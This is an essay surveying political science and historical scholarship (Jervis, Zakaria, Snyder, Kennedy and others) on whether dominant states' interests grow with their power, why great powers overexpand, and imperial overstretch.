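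Democratic institutions also give some protection against overreach, since citizens eventually suffer from failed wars and can elect someone who will end them. The political scientist Jack Snyder argues that democracies are better than most other great powers at correcting such mistakes. If Caverley is right, though, a democracy that can fight with borrowed money and few casualties will take longer to correct them.

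The case that a state's own institutions can replace outside checks is weakest for harm to other states. Other established democracies probably get some real protection from a dominant democracy's institutions, and countries whose friends can win an argument in its legislature get a little. The dominant state's voters do little to protect a dictatorship that none of them sympathize with, or the people who live under it. Some of America's past restraint may also have had a source other than institutional checks, since Fareed Zakaria attributes its slow expansion after the Civil War to a weak central government.

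## Evidence that a state's interests grow with its power

A benign state whose interests grow with its power could become dangerous even if no one in it becomes greedier or crueller. As it gets stronger, it will care about more things in more places, and will sometimes use force over them. Waltz's argument depends on something like this, since he holds that a state's position shapes its conduct more than its form of government does. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, which has kept roughly the same constitution since 1789 while its power has changed enormously.

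### Why power might breed ambition

During his 2000 campaign George W. Bush said that the United States needed a "more humble foreign policy". By 2003 he had invaded Iraq and claimed a right to act against threats before they were fully formed. Jervis, in *Understanding the Bush Doctrine* (2003), attributed some of this to chance. He guessed that Al Gore, who narrowly lost the election, would have invaded Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001 but not Iraq. But he called the policy "an accident waiting to happen", because he thought the United States was mostly behaving as a normal state does once it becomes dominant. He gave four reasons.

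A state that faces no outside check tends to feel few restraints of any kind, as America's dealings with its allies illustrate. Around 1950 the United States needed European help against the Soviet Union, so it had to take European views seriously. Once it had bombers and missiles that could cross oceans, it needed allies less. In 1956 it made Britain and France abandon their invasion of Egypt, and Jervis thinks it could not have rebuffed them like that five years earlier. After the Soviet collapse it needed allies even less. Egypt gained from American freedom of action in 1956, so weaker restraints don't always mean more harm, but nobody could make Washington use that freedom well.

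A stronger state also takes on more goals. The scholar Arnold Wolfers distinguished possession goals, such as holding territory or a trading privilege, from milieu goals, which involve shaping conditions beyond a state's borders. A state in danger must spend most of its effort keeping what it has, while a secure one can try to spread democracy or keep order in distant regions. Milieu goals often sound unselfish, and sometimes are, but they have no obvious stopping point. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush declared war on terrorists with a "global reach". He dropped that qualification after a quick victory in Afghanistan, and American troops went to the Philippines to help fight guerrillas who, in Jervis's view, hardly threatened Americans.

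Power also brings new fears. Some are psychological, because people take minor threats more seriously when the major ones disappear. Jervis thought that Americans in 2003 were as worried as they had been at the height of the Cold War, although a terrorist attack could do only a small fraction of the damage of a third world war. Other fears are reasonable, because a country with bases, investments and allies on every continent can lose something almost anywhere.

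His last reason is that dominant states worry about decline. A state that likes its present position expects change to leave it worse off, and psychologists have found that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A dominant state may therefore attack a weak country now instead of waiting to see whether it becomes a threat. It also has less reason to be patient when it is far stronger than its target, because it isn't risking the self-destruction Bismarck warned of when he called preventive war "suicide for fear of death".

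All this is plausible, but Jervis was explaining a policy that had already appeared. American power was about the same in 2000 as in 2002, so power can't explain why the policy changed when it did. Under Bill Clinton, the United States had a similar lead over every rival and usually worked hard to bring allies along. Jervis's answer is that dominance made cooperation a choice, and a different president could reverse that choice.

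His forecasts had mixed success. He correctly expected Americans to lose enthusiasm for remaking other countries once casualties mounted. He also thought new American bases in Central Asia might draw the United States deeper into the region's politics. Instead, Uzbekistan expelled the American forces in 2005, and the last American base in the region outside Afghanistan closed in 2014.

### The turbulent frontier

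Jervis based his worry about Central Asia on the work of John S. Galbraith, a historian of the British Empire. In *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), Galbraith describes a mid-Victorian London influenced by businessmen who thought colonies should pay their own way. Few of them wanted more colonies, yet the empire kept growing. He argues that every colony has a border, with people on the other side whom the colonial government does not control. If they raid the colony or fight one another, trade suffers, and the local governor sends troops to restore order. The colony then has a new border further out, with new neighbours it does not control.

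Malaya is one of his examples. In the early 1870s Britain held Singapore, Malacca and Penang, which Arifin and Rahimin (2026) describe as mainly trading ports, and its official policy was to stay out of the nearby Malay states. But in Perak, which had rich tin mines, rival princes claimed the throne and Chinese mining societies were at war. In September 1873 Lord Kimberley, the colonial secretary, asked the new governor, Sir Andrew Clarke, to report on whether Britain could do anything to restore order, and to consider placing a British officer in any of the states. According to *Britain's Intervention in Malaya*, historians have generally treated these instructions as the basis for British political control there.

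Clarke acted before reporting to his superiors. In January 1874 he met the chiefs at Pangkor, recognized one claimant as sultan of Perak, and had him accept a British Resident whose advice he had to follow on everything except Malay religion and custom. Britain now had an official to protect inside Perak. In 1875 local people killed the Resident, and Britain sent an army. By 1914 Britain had brought every Malay state south of Siam under its protection.

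Galbraith's account is rather generous to the British because it makes them sound like victims of disorder that others caused. *The Frontier in British India* argues that frontier administrators helped create and preserve turbulent regions, where they could govern by exceptional rules.

Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024) gives a better idea of how often men on the spot enlarged empires without permission. Anderson collected cases in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion between 1816 and 2014. In 55 of the 251 cases where he could establish who had made the decision, or 22 percent, people on the periphery had acted without authority from the capital. He counts western Malaya among them, although Kimberley's instructions had at least left room for expansion there.

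The group also includes Britain's conquests of the Maratha Empire in 1818, Sind in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849. In 1784 Parliament had passed a law declaring that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. Parliament doubtless meant this, but its good intentions did not prevent the conquests.

Agents were much more likely to act without authorization where the capital could not reach them quickly. Only 8 percent of acquisitions were unauthorized where the territory had a telegraph station, compared with 38 percent where it had none. Modern communications should therefore have weakened Galbraith's mechanism, but Japanese officers conquered Manchuria in 1931 and 1932 without orders from Tokyo, even though Tokyo could easily contact them.

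Acquisitions were also less likely to be unauthorized when they risked trouble with another great power or a strong regional one (9 percent, compared with 32 percent otherwise). The difference was still 14 percentage points after Anderson controlled for distance, date, regime and several other factors. Other strong states seem to have acted as a check, since governments have a good reason to disown a conquest that might start a serious war. Democracy made no clear difference. But Anderson could count only acquisitions that succeeded, so his data do not show how often a government made its agents give territory back.

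### Fifty-four chances to expand

Zakaria (1999), in *From Wealth to Power*, asks why the United States did so little abroad for so long despite its wealth. Between 1873 and 1913 its economy grew by about 5 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for Britain's, and by 1885 it had the largest share of world manufacturing. But around 1890 its army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and its navy was weaker than Italy's.

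He identified 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 when the United States had a distinct opportunity to extend its influence, in places including Canada, the Dominican Republic and Iceland. He defined expansion broadly, so the list includes the decision to start building an ocean-going navy as well as proposals to annex territory. He recorded whether the government took each opportunity and asked which of two theories better explained the outcomes.

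Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* compares two theories of why states expand. The first, which he calls defensive realism, holds that states expand when they feel threatened. The second, his own state-centred realism, holds that leaders try to expand when they think their power is growing, but can use only the part of the nation's wealth and manpower that their government can extract. According to Amr Sabet's review of the book, Zakaria judged a government's strength by the scope of its responsibilities, its autonomy from society, its coherence and its capacity.

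The United States began taking far more of its opportunities to expand around 1889. *From Wealth to Power* (1999), a review for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, reports that it took 6 of 22 before then (27 percent) and 25 of 32 afterwards (78 percent). The most important early success was the purchase of Alaska in 1867, and later ones included Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Philippines. Zakaria judged that his own theory explained 15 of the 22 early cases and defensive realism only 2, with 5 too unclear to assign.

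### Ambitious presidents and a reluctant Senate

These numbers support the realists, because presidents wanted to expand long before they managed to. *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose 1998) quotes Zakaria as writing that presidents and secretaries of state "tried repeatedly to convert the nation's rising power into influence abroad". William Seward, secretary of state from 1861 to 1869, was interested in acquiring Cuba and signed a treaty to buy two Caribbean islands from Denmark. President Grant wanted the Dominican Republic. Both men sought more territory even though no other state seriously threatened their republic.

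The same numbers also show that domestic institutions can restrain a rising power for a generation. The Senate never approved Seward's treaty with Denmark, and in 1870 it split 28 to 28 on Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic, well short of the two-thirds he needed. Zakaria treats this as the weakness of an immature state. The libertarian philosopher David Gordon, in his review *From Wealth to Power, by Fareed Zakaria* (The Mises Review, 1998), sees the constitution working as its framers intended. Gordon's reading fits the Dominican case well, though some senators opposed annexation because they did not want non-white citizens, a motive that had little to do with limited government.

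A lack of means or an unwilling legislature can keep a government from expanding. A state that is already dominant has the means, since it must have had an effective government and a large military budget to become so. Its legislature could still restrain it, but in the American case this restraint weakened as the country grew. The federal government acquired a professional civil service and a stronger presidency, largely to cope with industrialization at home. Civil service reform also made it easier to annex the Philippines, though few of its campaigners can have expected this. In 1900 President McKinley sent troops to China without consulting Congress, to help put down the Boxer uprising.

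Hawaii shows how a determined government could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. McKinley's treaty to annex the islands could not win that many votes, so in July 1898 Congress annexed them by joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

### How good the test is

Zakaria's judgment of what counted as an opportunity probably affected his results. He lists 22 opportunities for the 24 years before 1889 and 32 for the next 19 years, nearly twice the rate. More opportunities may have arisen in the later period, but ambitious officials also look for them, and any that nobody noticed are probably missing from the list. The cases are not independent either, since the United States took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in the same war.

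Gordon objects that Zakaria counted decisions to expand and decisions not to expand as equally good confirmation of his theory, so nothing could disprove it. This is too harsh, because a theory can predict both outcomes if it specifies in advance when to expect each. But anyone testing the theory has to measure the government's strength without looking at the outcome. If a defeat in the Senate is part of the evidence that the government was weak, the theory explains very little. Alan Ryan calls it a near-tautology for much the same reason in *A theory of growing concerns* (Times Higher Education, 1998).

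Sabet adds that national wealth and government strength are hard to separate as causes, because by Zakaria's own account the growing economy created a need for a professional bureaucracy. This is a problem for the theory. If wealth also tends to strengthen governments, the restraint that a weak government places on a rich country will fade just as it becomes most useful.

James K. Polk is the most awkward counterexample. FEE points out that the national government was far weaker under Polk, from 1845 to 1849, than under Grover Cleveland in the 1880s. Yet Polk took about half of Mexico's territory. He began the war with fewer than 9,000 regular soldiers and relied heavily on volunteers. Mexico was close and badly divided, many Americans wanted its land, and Congress voted for the war by large majorities. Polk's success suggests that a weak government restrains expansion mainly when expansion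 is difficult or unpopular.

The 1930s pose the opposite problem for Zakaria's theory. The United States was by then the richest country in the world, with a powerful president and a rapidly growing federal government, but Congress passed a series of neutrality laws to keep it out of foreign wars. Ryan notes that Zakaria admits his theory is not much use for that decade. Most Americans thought entering the First World War had been a mistake, and their opinion restrained the government even though it had the means to act.

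### Ideas, threats and other people's navies

Hawaii also shows how much a president's beliefs can matter. In January 1893 a group of settlers, many of them American, overthrew the Hawaiian queen while American marines were ashore. President Harrison quickly sent the Senate a treaty of annexation. American power had not changed when Cleveland returned to office in March, but he withdrew the treaty within days because he suspected that American officials had behaved badly.

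But Hawaii was still weak when McKinley became president four years later. Ideology seems to have determined when the United States annexed the islands, while American power kept annexation possible until a president wanted it. This is one way a small annual risk of bad behaviour can add up over time.

Threats are harder to rule out as a cause of a state's growing interests. Zakaria found that the United States usually pulled back when it faced a real threat and became more active as it grew safer, the reverse of what defensive realism predicts. But if Jervis is right that power brings new fears, power and threat overlap as explanations, because a strong state will sincerely feel threatened by things that a weaker one would ignore. Rose describes a study by the historian Melvyn Leffler, who found this among American officials after 1945. They worried less about an immediate Soviet attack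 than about a future challenge to the world they wanted. Rose remarks that the United States defined its interests more narrowly earlier in its history, when it had the same ideals and institutions but less power.

Interests may not shrink as readily as they grow. Rose also discusses Aaron Friedberg's study of Britain around 1900, when its relative power was falling. British officials did not simply cut their ambitions to match. They measured their decline with familiar but misleading numbers, ignored some serious weaknesses and created new problems while solving others. A state that takes on commitments as it grows stronger, and is slow to drop them when it weakens, could easily end up with more than it can defend.

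Foreign power may account for some of the restraint that Zakaria attributes to weak government. Canada was one of the places he considered, and invading it would have meant fighting the British Empire. American expansion also did not always need a strong government. *Introduction* (Evers and Grynaviski 2024) explains the early American empire in the Pacific as the work of entrepreneurs. In 1856, for example, Congress let citizens who found guano on unclaimed islands claim those islands for the United States.

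### Rich countries that stayed at home

Other industrial countries expanded, as the United States did. An essay published by NBR, an American research institute that studies Asia, reports that Western powers controlled 55 percent of the world's land in 1800, 67 percent in 1878 and 84 percent by 1914. These figures fit the idea that power encourages ambition.

Japan and West Germany became rich after 1945 without expanding. By the end of the 1960s they had the second- and third-largest economies in the non-communist world. Both had attempted enormous conquests a generation earlier, when they were much poorer. Their history is evidence against the view that wealth by itself makes states aggressive.

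Germany and Japan had become democracies, and many of their citizens wanted no more war. Japan's constitution renounced it. Both countries could also buy oil and sell cars without conquering anyone. But both hosted American troops and had an American promise of protection. Jervis observes that American dominance involves using force on behalf of other countries so that they will not need powerful militaries of their own. He also notes that as late as 2003, Germans worried that too many American troops would leave. The United States was also far stronger than either country and could have stopped a new attempt at conquest.

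Germany and Japan grew rich after the Second World War without expanding, but they did so under American protection, so it's impossible to say how much of their restraint came from their own institutions and how much from that protection. They are strong evidence that a rich state need not expand, but because neither has ever had unbalanced power, we can learn little from them about how a rich state would use it. Both have begun to rearm as their surroundings have become more dangerous, though neither has shown any wish for new territory. In December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Japan decided to raise its defence spending to 2 percent of national output by 2027, about double the level it had kept to for decades. In 2025 Germany loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing so that it could spend more on defence.

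## Comparative case studies of why great powers overexpand

Before 1945, Germany and Japan kept expanding until coalitions defeated and occupied them. Even an ambitious government should stop when its conquests start to weaken it, so ambition alone does not explain this. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder compared five industrial powers to find out why some did not stop.

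A state overexpands when its expansion leaves it worse off or provokes a coalition against it. The historian Paul Kennedy stresses the strain that foreign commitments put on an economy, but Snyder asks why leaders choose such commitments. He thinks the most direct cause is a belief that a state can be safe only if it expands, and he uses domestic politics to explain why this belief survives so much evidence against it. He studies the danger that a powerful state poses to itself, although foreigners suffered in all five of his cases.

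### The myths of empire

One belief that Snyder calls a myth is that each conquest provides resources for the next and each loss brings on another. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, even Lord Salisbury, Britain's sceptical prime minister, accepted that if a few French explorers held Fashoda, France might dam the Nile. Egypt would then rebel, Britain would lose the Suez Canal and its route to India, India would mutiny, and the British economy would collapse. Snyder thinks that none of these steps stands up to scrutiny. Even if each of the five had a 50% chance of happening given the one before it, the chance of all five happening would be only about 1 in 32.

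Conquests also tend to become less worthwhile as an empire expands. The valuable places run out and the cost of governing rises with the territory, according to Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book. Japan wanted an empire that could supply everything it needed for war, but after every advance it still needed something more.

Another myth is that the attacker has the advantage. Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up Germany's plan for invading France, used to say that an army too weak to attack the whole enemy should attack a section. Snyder (2003) answers in *Imperial Temptations* that the weaker side normally defends, because holding home ground is easier than capturing an enemy's strongholds. Defenders also tend to care more about the outcome, and a preventive attack turns a possible enemy into a certain one. Some attacks do succeed. Prussia quickly beat Austria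 in 1866 and France in 1870, but Bismarck had taken care to fight one great power at a time.

Many leaders have also believed that threats make other states give way. They often see the enemy as both implacable and too feeble to fight back, a contradictory picture that Snyder calls a paper tiger. German naval planners expected Britain to use its superior fleet to strangle Germany's trade, but did not expect it to make much effort to stay superior. In 1905 Germany provoked a crisis over Morocco to show France that Britain would not support it. Britain backed France, and the two countries grew closer.

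Whether threats make other states give in depends on the balance of power. Schroeder found that weaker states sometimes join the stronger side, but German threats failed because France had strong friends. A country without such friends might well give in, so threats could often work for a state with unbalanced power.

### How three bad projects pass

Expansion can benefit a shipbuilder or a general even when it harms the country as a whole. The people who gain are few and well organized, while the losses are spread across millions of others, each of whom loses too little to resist much. But a group that gains from expansion is rarely strong enough to get its way alone, so it trades support with other groups, a practice political scientists call logrolling.

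Suppose an army, a navy and a party of landowners run a country together and decide by majority vote. Each wants a project that is worth 10 million to it but costs the country 15 million. Each of the three groups pays 2 million of that cost, and the rest of the country pays the other 9 million. If the groups vote on each project separately, it fails by two to one, because only its sponsor gains. If they agree to support one another, all three projects pass, and each group receives 10 million and pays 6 million.

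Suppose foreign powers would tolerate any two of these projects but would form an alliance if the country adopted all three. Defending against the alliance costs another 45 million, which people pay in the same proportions as before.

| Gains and losses, in millions | The three groups | Everyone else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | sponsor +8, others −2 each | −9 | −5 |
| All three projects | +4 each | −27 | −15 |
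| All three, with a hostile alliance | −2 each | −54 | −60 |

Once the alliance forms, even the three groups lose 2 million each, but none of them wants to back down alone. A group that gave up its own project would prevent the alliance, but it would still pay 4 million toward the other two projects and get nothing back, so all three would have to back down together.

A shipbuilder who wants the public to pay for a fleet says that the nation needs it to survive, because the public is unlikely to pay just to benefit shipbuilders. His partners make similar arguments for their own projects, so the public hears warnings of danger from all of them. These groups may also control the information that could prove them wrong. The German army and navy kept secret the internal documents that revealed serious flaws in their war plans. In Japan, the authorities fired the experts on a civilian planning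 board after it pointed out contradictions in the militarists' ideas.

In time many people, including some of the leaders, come to believe these arguments. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this blowback. In Snyder's account, Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers knew they were manipulating the public, but the generation that formed the Nazi movement was entirely sincere. This step is the hardest to check, because politicians will repeat a slogan in public whether or not they believe it.

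### Five great powers

Snyder tested his theory against two others. Realists can argue that expansion is risky but staying put may be riskier. Snyder objects that aggression usually provokes an opposing coalition, as realists themselves teach. Psychological theories hold that leaders draw crude lessons from early successes and cling to them after they stop working. Snyder objects that there are plenty of lessons about failed expansion in history, and that leaders choose the lessons they like.

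Germany fits Snyder's own theory best. It industrialized late and fast, and banks concentrated their money in a few huge firms, which formed cartels. These firms shared power with the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, and with an army largely free of civilian control. In a passage that Howl at Pluto's *Quote of the day* (2013) reprints, Snyder explains how each group got what it wanted. The Junkers' grain tariffs angered Russia, the fleet that industry and the navy wanted angered Britain, and the army adopted a war plan that would turn nearly all of Europe against Germany.

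Country Studies' *Foreign Policy in the Wilhelmine Era* likewise attributes Russia's move toward France to trade policy, and Britain's move toward both to the fleet. But it wrongly states that Russia declined to renew its treaty with Germany. Russia wanted to renew it in 1890, and Germany refused. Diplomats made that decision, and the landowners' tariffs don't explain it.

Japan also industrialized late, and its armed forces were largely beyond civilian control. The army wanted to prepare for war with the Soviet Union, while the navy wanted to expand toward the oil of South-East Asia. In 1936 the government adopted both aims. Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, who helped instigate the seizure of Manchuria, thought war with the United States was inevitable but expected the Americans to stand by while Japan conquered the resources it would need to fight them. By 1941 Japan was stuck in a war in China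 and faced an American oil embargo, and it responded by attacking the United States as well.

Britain and the United States overexpanded too, but they were better at pulling back. The political scientist Robert Kelly, in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, explains that they industrialized early and gradually, so they had fewer giant firms with close ties to the state and more groups competing for influence. In the numerical example, this would be like giving everyone else a vote. Britain won the Boer War of 1899–1902 at great expense, then settled its quarrels with France and Russia to concentrate on Germany. Snyder calls the American war in Vietnam a clear case of overextension. He notes, in passages quoted in The American Conservative's *America, Kissinger, and the Overexpansion Trap*, that America's own allies denied its credibility was at stake there. But the United States did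 leave, and in 1991 he described its overstretch as "moderate and self-correcting".

The Soviet Union was what Snyder calls a unitary system, in which a dictator or a small ruling group can discipline the interests below it. Such rulers have to weigh the combined burden of all the projects. Nikita Khrushchev pressured West Berlin and sent missiles to Cuba, hoping the West would give way, but he backed down when it stood firm.

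The claim that unitary systems overexpand less than cartelized ones rests on the Soviet case alone, and some other dictators don't fit it well. By 1941 nobody in Germany could overrule Hitler, and he invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain. Blowback may help explain Hitler's beliefs, but it doesn't make one-man rule any safer.

Susan Shirk, a specialist in Chinese politics, told China Leadership Monitor that Snyder's book inspired her account of China's overreach under Hu Jintao, who led the Communist Party from 2002 to 2012. According to a review of her work by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, members of the party's top committee pushed the interests of their own departments, and Hu was too weak to set priorities among them. This supports Snyder's theory. But Shirk also finds overreach under Xi Jinping, who has far more personal power. Officials carry out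 his policies in more extreme forms than he intended and do not dare to report the harm. Without such reports, even a single ruler cannot weigh the drawbacks of expansion.

### Preventive war in Iraq

In *Imperial Temptations*, published in the spring of 2003, around the time the United States invaded Iraq, Snyder argued that the Bush administration was repeating the old myths almost point by point. Its 2002 national security strategy stated that "our best defense is a good offense." Officials said that nothing could deter Saddam Hussein from using weapons of mass destruction, but Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, also expected Iraqis to disobey if Saddam ordered them to use such weapons against an American invasion. This repeated the paper tiger myth, since an invasion would have given Saddam the strongest possible motive to use the weapons.

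Snyder was also suspicious of how well all the arguments for the Iraq war agreed. Its supporters said that the war would be cheap, reluctant allies would come round, Iraq would become a democracy and Arabs would be grateful. Real decisions usually involve trade-offs, so when every consideration favours one policy, people have probably chosen the policy first and found the reasons afterwards. This is a useful test, though occasionally a policy does have everything in its favour.

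His warnings about the war were mostly right. Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis had died by the end of 2011. But he was too hopeful when he praised the administration for working through the United Nations and thought America could moderate its policies "before much damage is done". The evidence on whether threats attract followers was mixed. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, although it had been seeking relief from sanctions since before the invasion. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

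The Iraq war does not fit Snyder's 1991 theory very well, because he did not find a cartel of interests behind it. He rejected the suspicion that the White House had invented the crisis to win the 2002 elections. He blamed the war on habits of thought left over from the Cold War, fear after the September 2001 attacks, and the temptation of having so much power that almost any military aim seemed possible.

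Snyder, Shapiro and Bloch-Elkon (2009) later explained how dominance might produce this temptation. In *Free hand abroad divide and rule at home*, they argue that when one state is far stronger than the rest, the immediate costs and risks of war look manageable to it. The serious costs are indirect and come later, so politicians can dispute what they will be. They acknowledge that a dominant state could just as well use its freedom to stay out of other countries' troubles. What it does depends on ideology and domestic politics. Their argument is more specific than Waltz's claim that policy becomes capricious without a serious threat. Without a strong rival, which tends to expose a state's mistakes quickly, a dominant state can go on arguing about them for years.

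The American Conservative concluded in 2020 that Snyder's praise for American self-correction was no longer credible after nearly two decades in Afghanistan and almost three of hostilities in Iraq. It accused Congress of approving whatever presidents wanted. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021, but correcting the mistake took twenty years, perhaps partly because, as Caverley argues, many voters hardly feel the cost of such wars. Neither war came close to destroying the United States, however, so "moderate" still seems a fair description of the danger to Americans.

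### Whether they overexpanded at all

Kelly doubts how far the book's argument generalizes. It covers five countries, only one of them outside the West, and Snyder admits that the theory does not apply to empires before industrialization. Kelly also thinks the theory is almost too complicated, since a long chain of causes leads from late industrialization to a lost war.

With so few countries, the effect of cartels is hard to separate from that of other things Germany and Japan had in common. Germany lay between France and Russia, and Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, while the sea protected Britain and America. Fear for their security might explain the pattern about as well as cartels do. Snyder can reply that Germany's geography was the same under Bismarck, who kept France without a great-power ally for almost twenty years after 1871.

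People also disagree about which cases count as overexpansion. In 1991 Snyder judged that the United States had lost nothing out of proportion to what it gained from the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The American Conservative calls this premature, because the war began an entanglement that lasted three decades. Howl at Pluto quotes Mearsheimer, who calls Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 "a calculated risk" that almost succeeded. Because a reasonable risk can still fail, Germany's defeat isn't enough to show that the decision was bad. Snyder needs evidence of what German leaders could have known at the time, so the secret documents matter more to his case than the defeat does.

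Offensive and defensive realists disagree about how often risky expansion makes sense. Taliaferro (2000), in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, sides with the defensive realists and lists conditions that matter, including the balance between attack and defence. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, rejects both sides' assumption that states mainly seek security. He finds it preposterous to treat Hitler's foreign policy as a rational attempt to make Germany safer.

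Rendall's own explanation is a kind of natural selection. Survival is easy for a modern state, and countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it. Sweden and the Netherlands stopped competing as great powers long ago and still survive. It is much harder to become a great power and remain one, and states with expansionist institutions and beliefs are more likely to do so. If Rendall is right, Snyder's puzzle results partly from looking only at great powers, which gained that status by taking risks.

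This would reduce the chance of a benign dominant state, since the states most likely to reach that position would also be among the most inclined to expand. Rendall thinks democracy restrains expansion, because voters highly value their own safety and tend to remove leaders who endanger it. Competition can also set back states that expand, as it did when Germany and Japan lost their places among the great powers.

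### What stopped them

Foreign resistance helped end overexpansion in all five countries. Coalitions defeated Germany and Japan. Britain changed course after the Boers made its empire more expensive, while several great powers were challenging it elsewhere. Soviet leaders backed down over Berlin and Cuba because the United States resisted. No coalition of great powers fought the Americans in Vietnam, but the Soviet Union and China armed the North, which would not give up, and American voters eventually turned against the war. Domestic institutions seem to have determined how much resistance it took to stop each country. The British and Americans changed course after expensive wars, whereas Germany and Japan went on until they were completely defeated.

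Snyder's choice of cases makes foreign resistance look more necessary for stopping expansion than it may be, because he studied countries at the height of their expansion. That excludes cases where a legislature stopped expansion before it started, as the US Senate did in 1870 when it refused to annex the Dominican Republic.

A state with unbalanced power would have no equal, but Snyder thinks it could still face effective resistance. Small countries and rebel movements have worn down much stronger states, as in Algeria and Vietnam, because they cared more about the outcome. A state that attacks many opponents at once may also unite them in a coalition that they could not organize on their own, as Napoleon and Hitler did. Weak states may acquire nuclear weapons to deter a dominant state from attacking. All this takes time, and the people who resist suffer much of the harm. If a dominant state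 could defeat such opponents with little loss, it might benefit from expansion, and the beliefs that Snyder calls myths would be closer to the truth.

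## Economic evidence on imperial overstretch and retrenchment

A dominant state that can beat its opponents with little loss might still spend itself into decline. The historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers economic change and war since 1500, explains how this can happen when a country has more commitments than it can afford to defend. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch. A benign state can suffer from it too, because protecting allies costs money, as conquest does.

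### How overstretch works

Kennedy observes that a country needs wealth to pay for armed forces, and armed forces to protect its wealth. A leading country tends to acquire its bases, colonies and allies when its economy is furthest ahead. Other countries then catch up and can afford bigger armies and fleets, so the leader has to spend more to defend the same places. In a passage that Niall Ferguson quotes in *Understretch*, a chapter of *The Cash Nexus* (2001), Kennedy says that declining powers instinctively spend more on security, which takes money away from investment. Their economies then grow more slowly, making the next increase in military spending harder to afford.

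Suppose a country's commitments cost 5 percent of its output, and the cost rises by 3 percent a year while the economy grows by only 1.5 percent. The burden, as a share of output, grows each year by a factor of 1.03/1.015, or about 1.0148. It doubles after

ln 2 / ln(1.03/1.015) ≈ 47 years

By then the country is spending 10 percent of its output on its commitments. If its economy had grown by 2.5 percent a year, the burden would have taken about 142 years to double.

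This calculation leaves out Kennedy's claim that military spending slows growth. To include it, suppose that every extra percentage point of output spent on commitments takes a tenth of a point off the growth rate. The burden then doubles only about six years sooner. In this example, at least, the burden rises mostly because costs outpace the economy, and slower growth speeds this up only a little. Kennedy could be wrong about military spending and growth and still be right about overstretch, as long as something keeps pushing the cost of commitments up.

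### Spain and Britain

Habsburg Spain had many enemies. It fought the Dutch for most of the eighty years after 1568, and at various times it was also at war with the Ottomans, the English and the French. Ferguson reports that its American conquests brought in 121 million ducats between 1548 and 1598, or 12 to 24 percent of Castile's revenue, while the yearly cost of fighting abroad at least quadrupled. He also writes that the fighting in the Netherlands consumed 218 million ducats a year, but that must be the total for the whole war, since his own figures put Castile's entire revenue at only about 10 to 20 million a year. When Philip II died in 1598, interest on the crown's debts took about two-thirds of its revenue. Montesquieu blamed Spain's troubles on silver, but Kennedy gives more weight to the wars.

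Britain is a less clear case. It made about 23 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 and less than 14 percent in 1913, by which time the United States and Germany had overtaken it. Kennedy remarked that a map of American bases in the 1980s looked much like one of British bases at the height of Britain's overstretch. But Britain spent only about 3 percent of its output on defence just before the First World War and could have afforded more. Its difficulty was that several rivals were growing at once in different parts of the world. The two world wars then did far more damage to its finances than the empire had in peacetime.

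Britain's later retreat shows how financial pressure can end a military commitment abruptly. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, investors sold pounds, and the United States refused to help support the currency until the British agreed to withdraw. Duckenfield, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, warns that debt could one day bring the United States to a similar "Suez moment". Even after 1956, British officials could not agree to cut back promptly. They reviewed the country's world role from 1959 to 1963, but the government did not announce a withdrawal from most of its bases in Asia and the Gulf until January 1968, two months after it had to devalue the pound.

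An empire can also bring in money. Ferguson lists several wars that paid for themselves. In 1871 Germany made France pay 5 billion francs, about a quarter of French annual output and four times Prussia's defence budget for the previous year. In 1895 Japan made China pay an indemnity of about double what the war had cost. Such profits were unusual, and even Nazi Germany, which plundered most of Europe, took in far less than it spent on the war.

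A benign state gives up this kind of income. After 1945 the United States paid to rebuild western Europe and Japan, which Ferguson calls "reverse reparations". It got trading partners and loyal allies in return, and some of those allies help pay for American bases. Still, a state that protects others without taxing them has to raise most of the money at home, so overstretch may be a greater danger to a benign dominant power than to a predatory one.

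### The Soviet collapse and American growth

According to *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (Porter 2015), most of the argument about Kennedy's book has concerned 38 pages on the United States, which he added at his publisher's request. Kennedy wrote that the United States had more interests and obligations than it could defend at once, and that it had taken them on when its share of the world economy was much larger. Four years after the book came out, the Soviet Union broke up. The American economy boomed in the 1990s, and Japan, which many Americans had expected to overtake them, stagnated.

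Kennedy's mechanism fits the Soviet Union better than the United States. He had written that American problems were "probably nowhere near as great as those of its Soviet rival", so critics who said he had picked the wrong superpower were a little unfair. The Soviet Union tried to match a much richer opponent and, by some estimates, spent 20 percent or more of its output on defence. Its collapse supports Kennedy but does not prove that overstretch was the main cause, because central planning, national movements in the republics and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also contributed.

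The political scientist Joseph Nye made a more damaging criticism in *Bound to Lead* (1990). Defence spending fell from about 10 percent of American output in the 1950s to about 6 percent in the late 1980s, so any harm overstretch did to the economy should have been shrinking. Nye also argued that America's lead in 1945 was artificially large because the war had wrecked its competitors, and that much of its later decline was just their recovery. Kennedy himself had said something similar. Porter adds that Nye and Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, thought defence spending was not necessarily a drain on the economy, and that American allies joined willingly, unlike the subjects of earlier empires.

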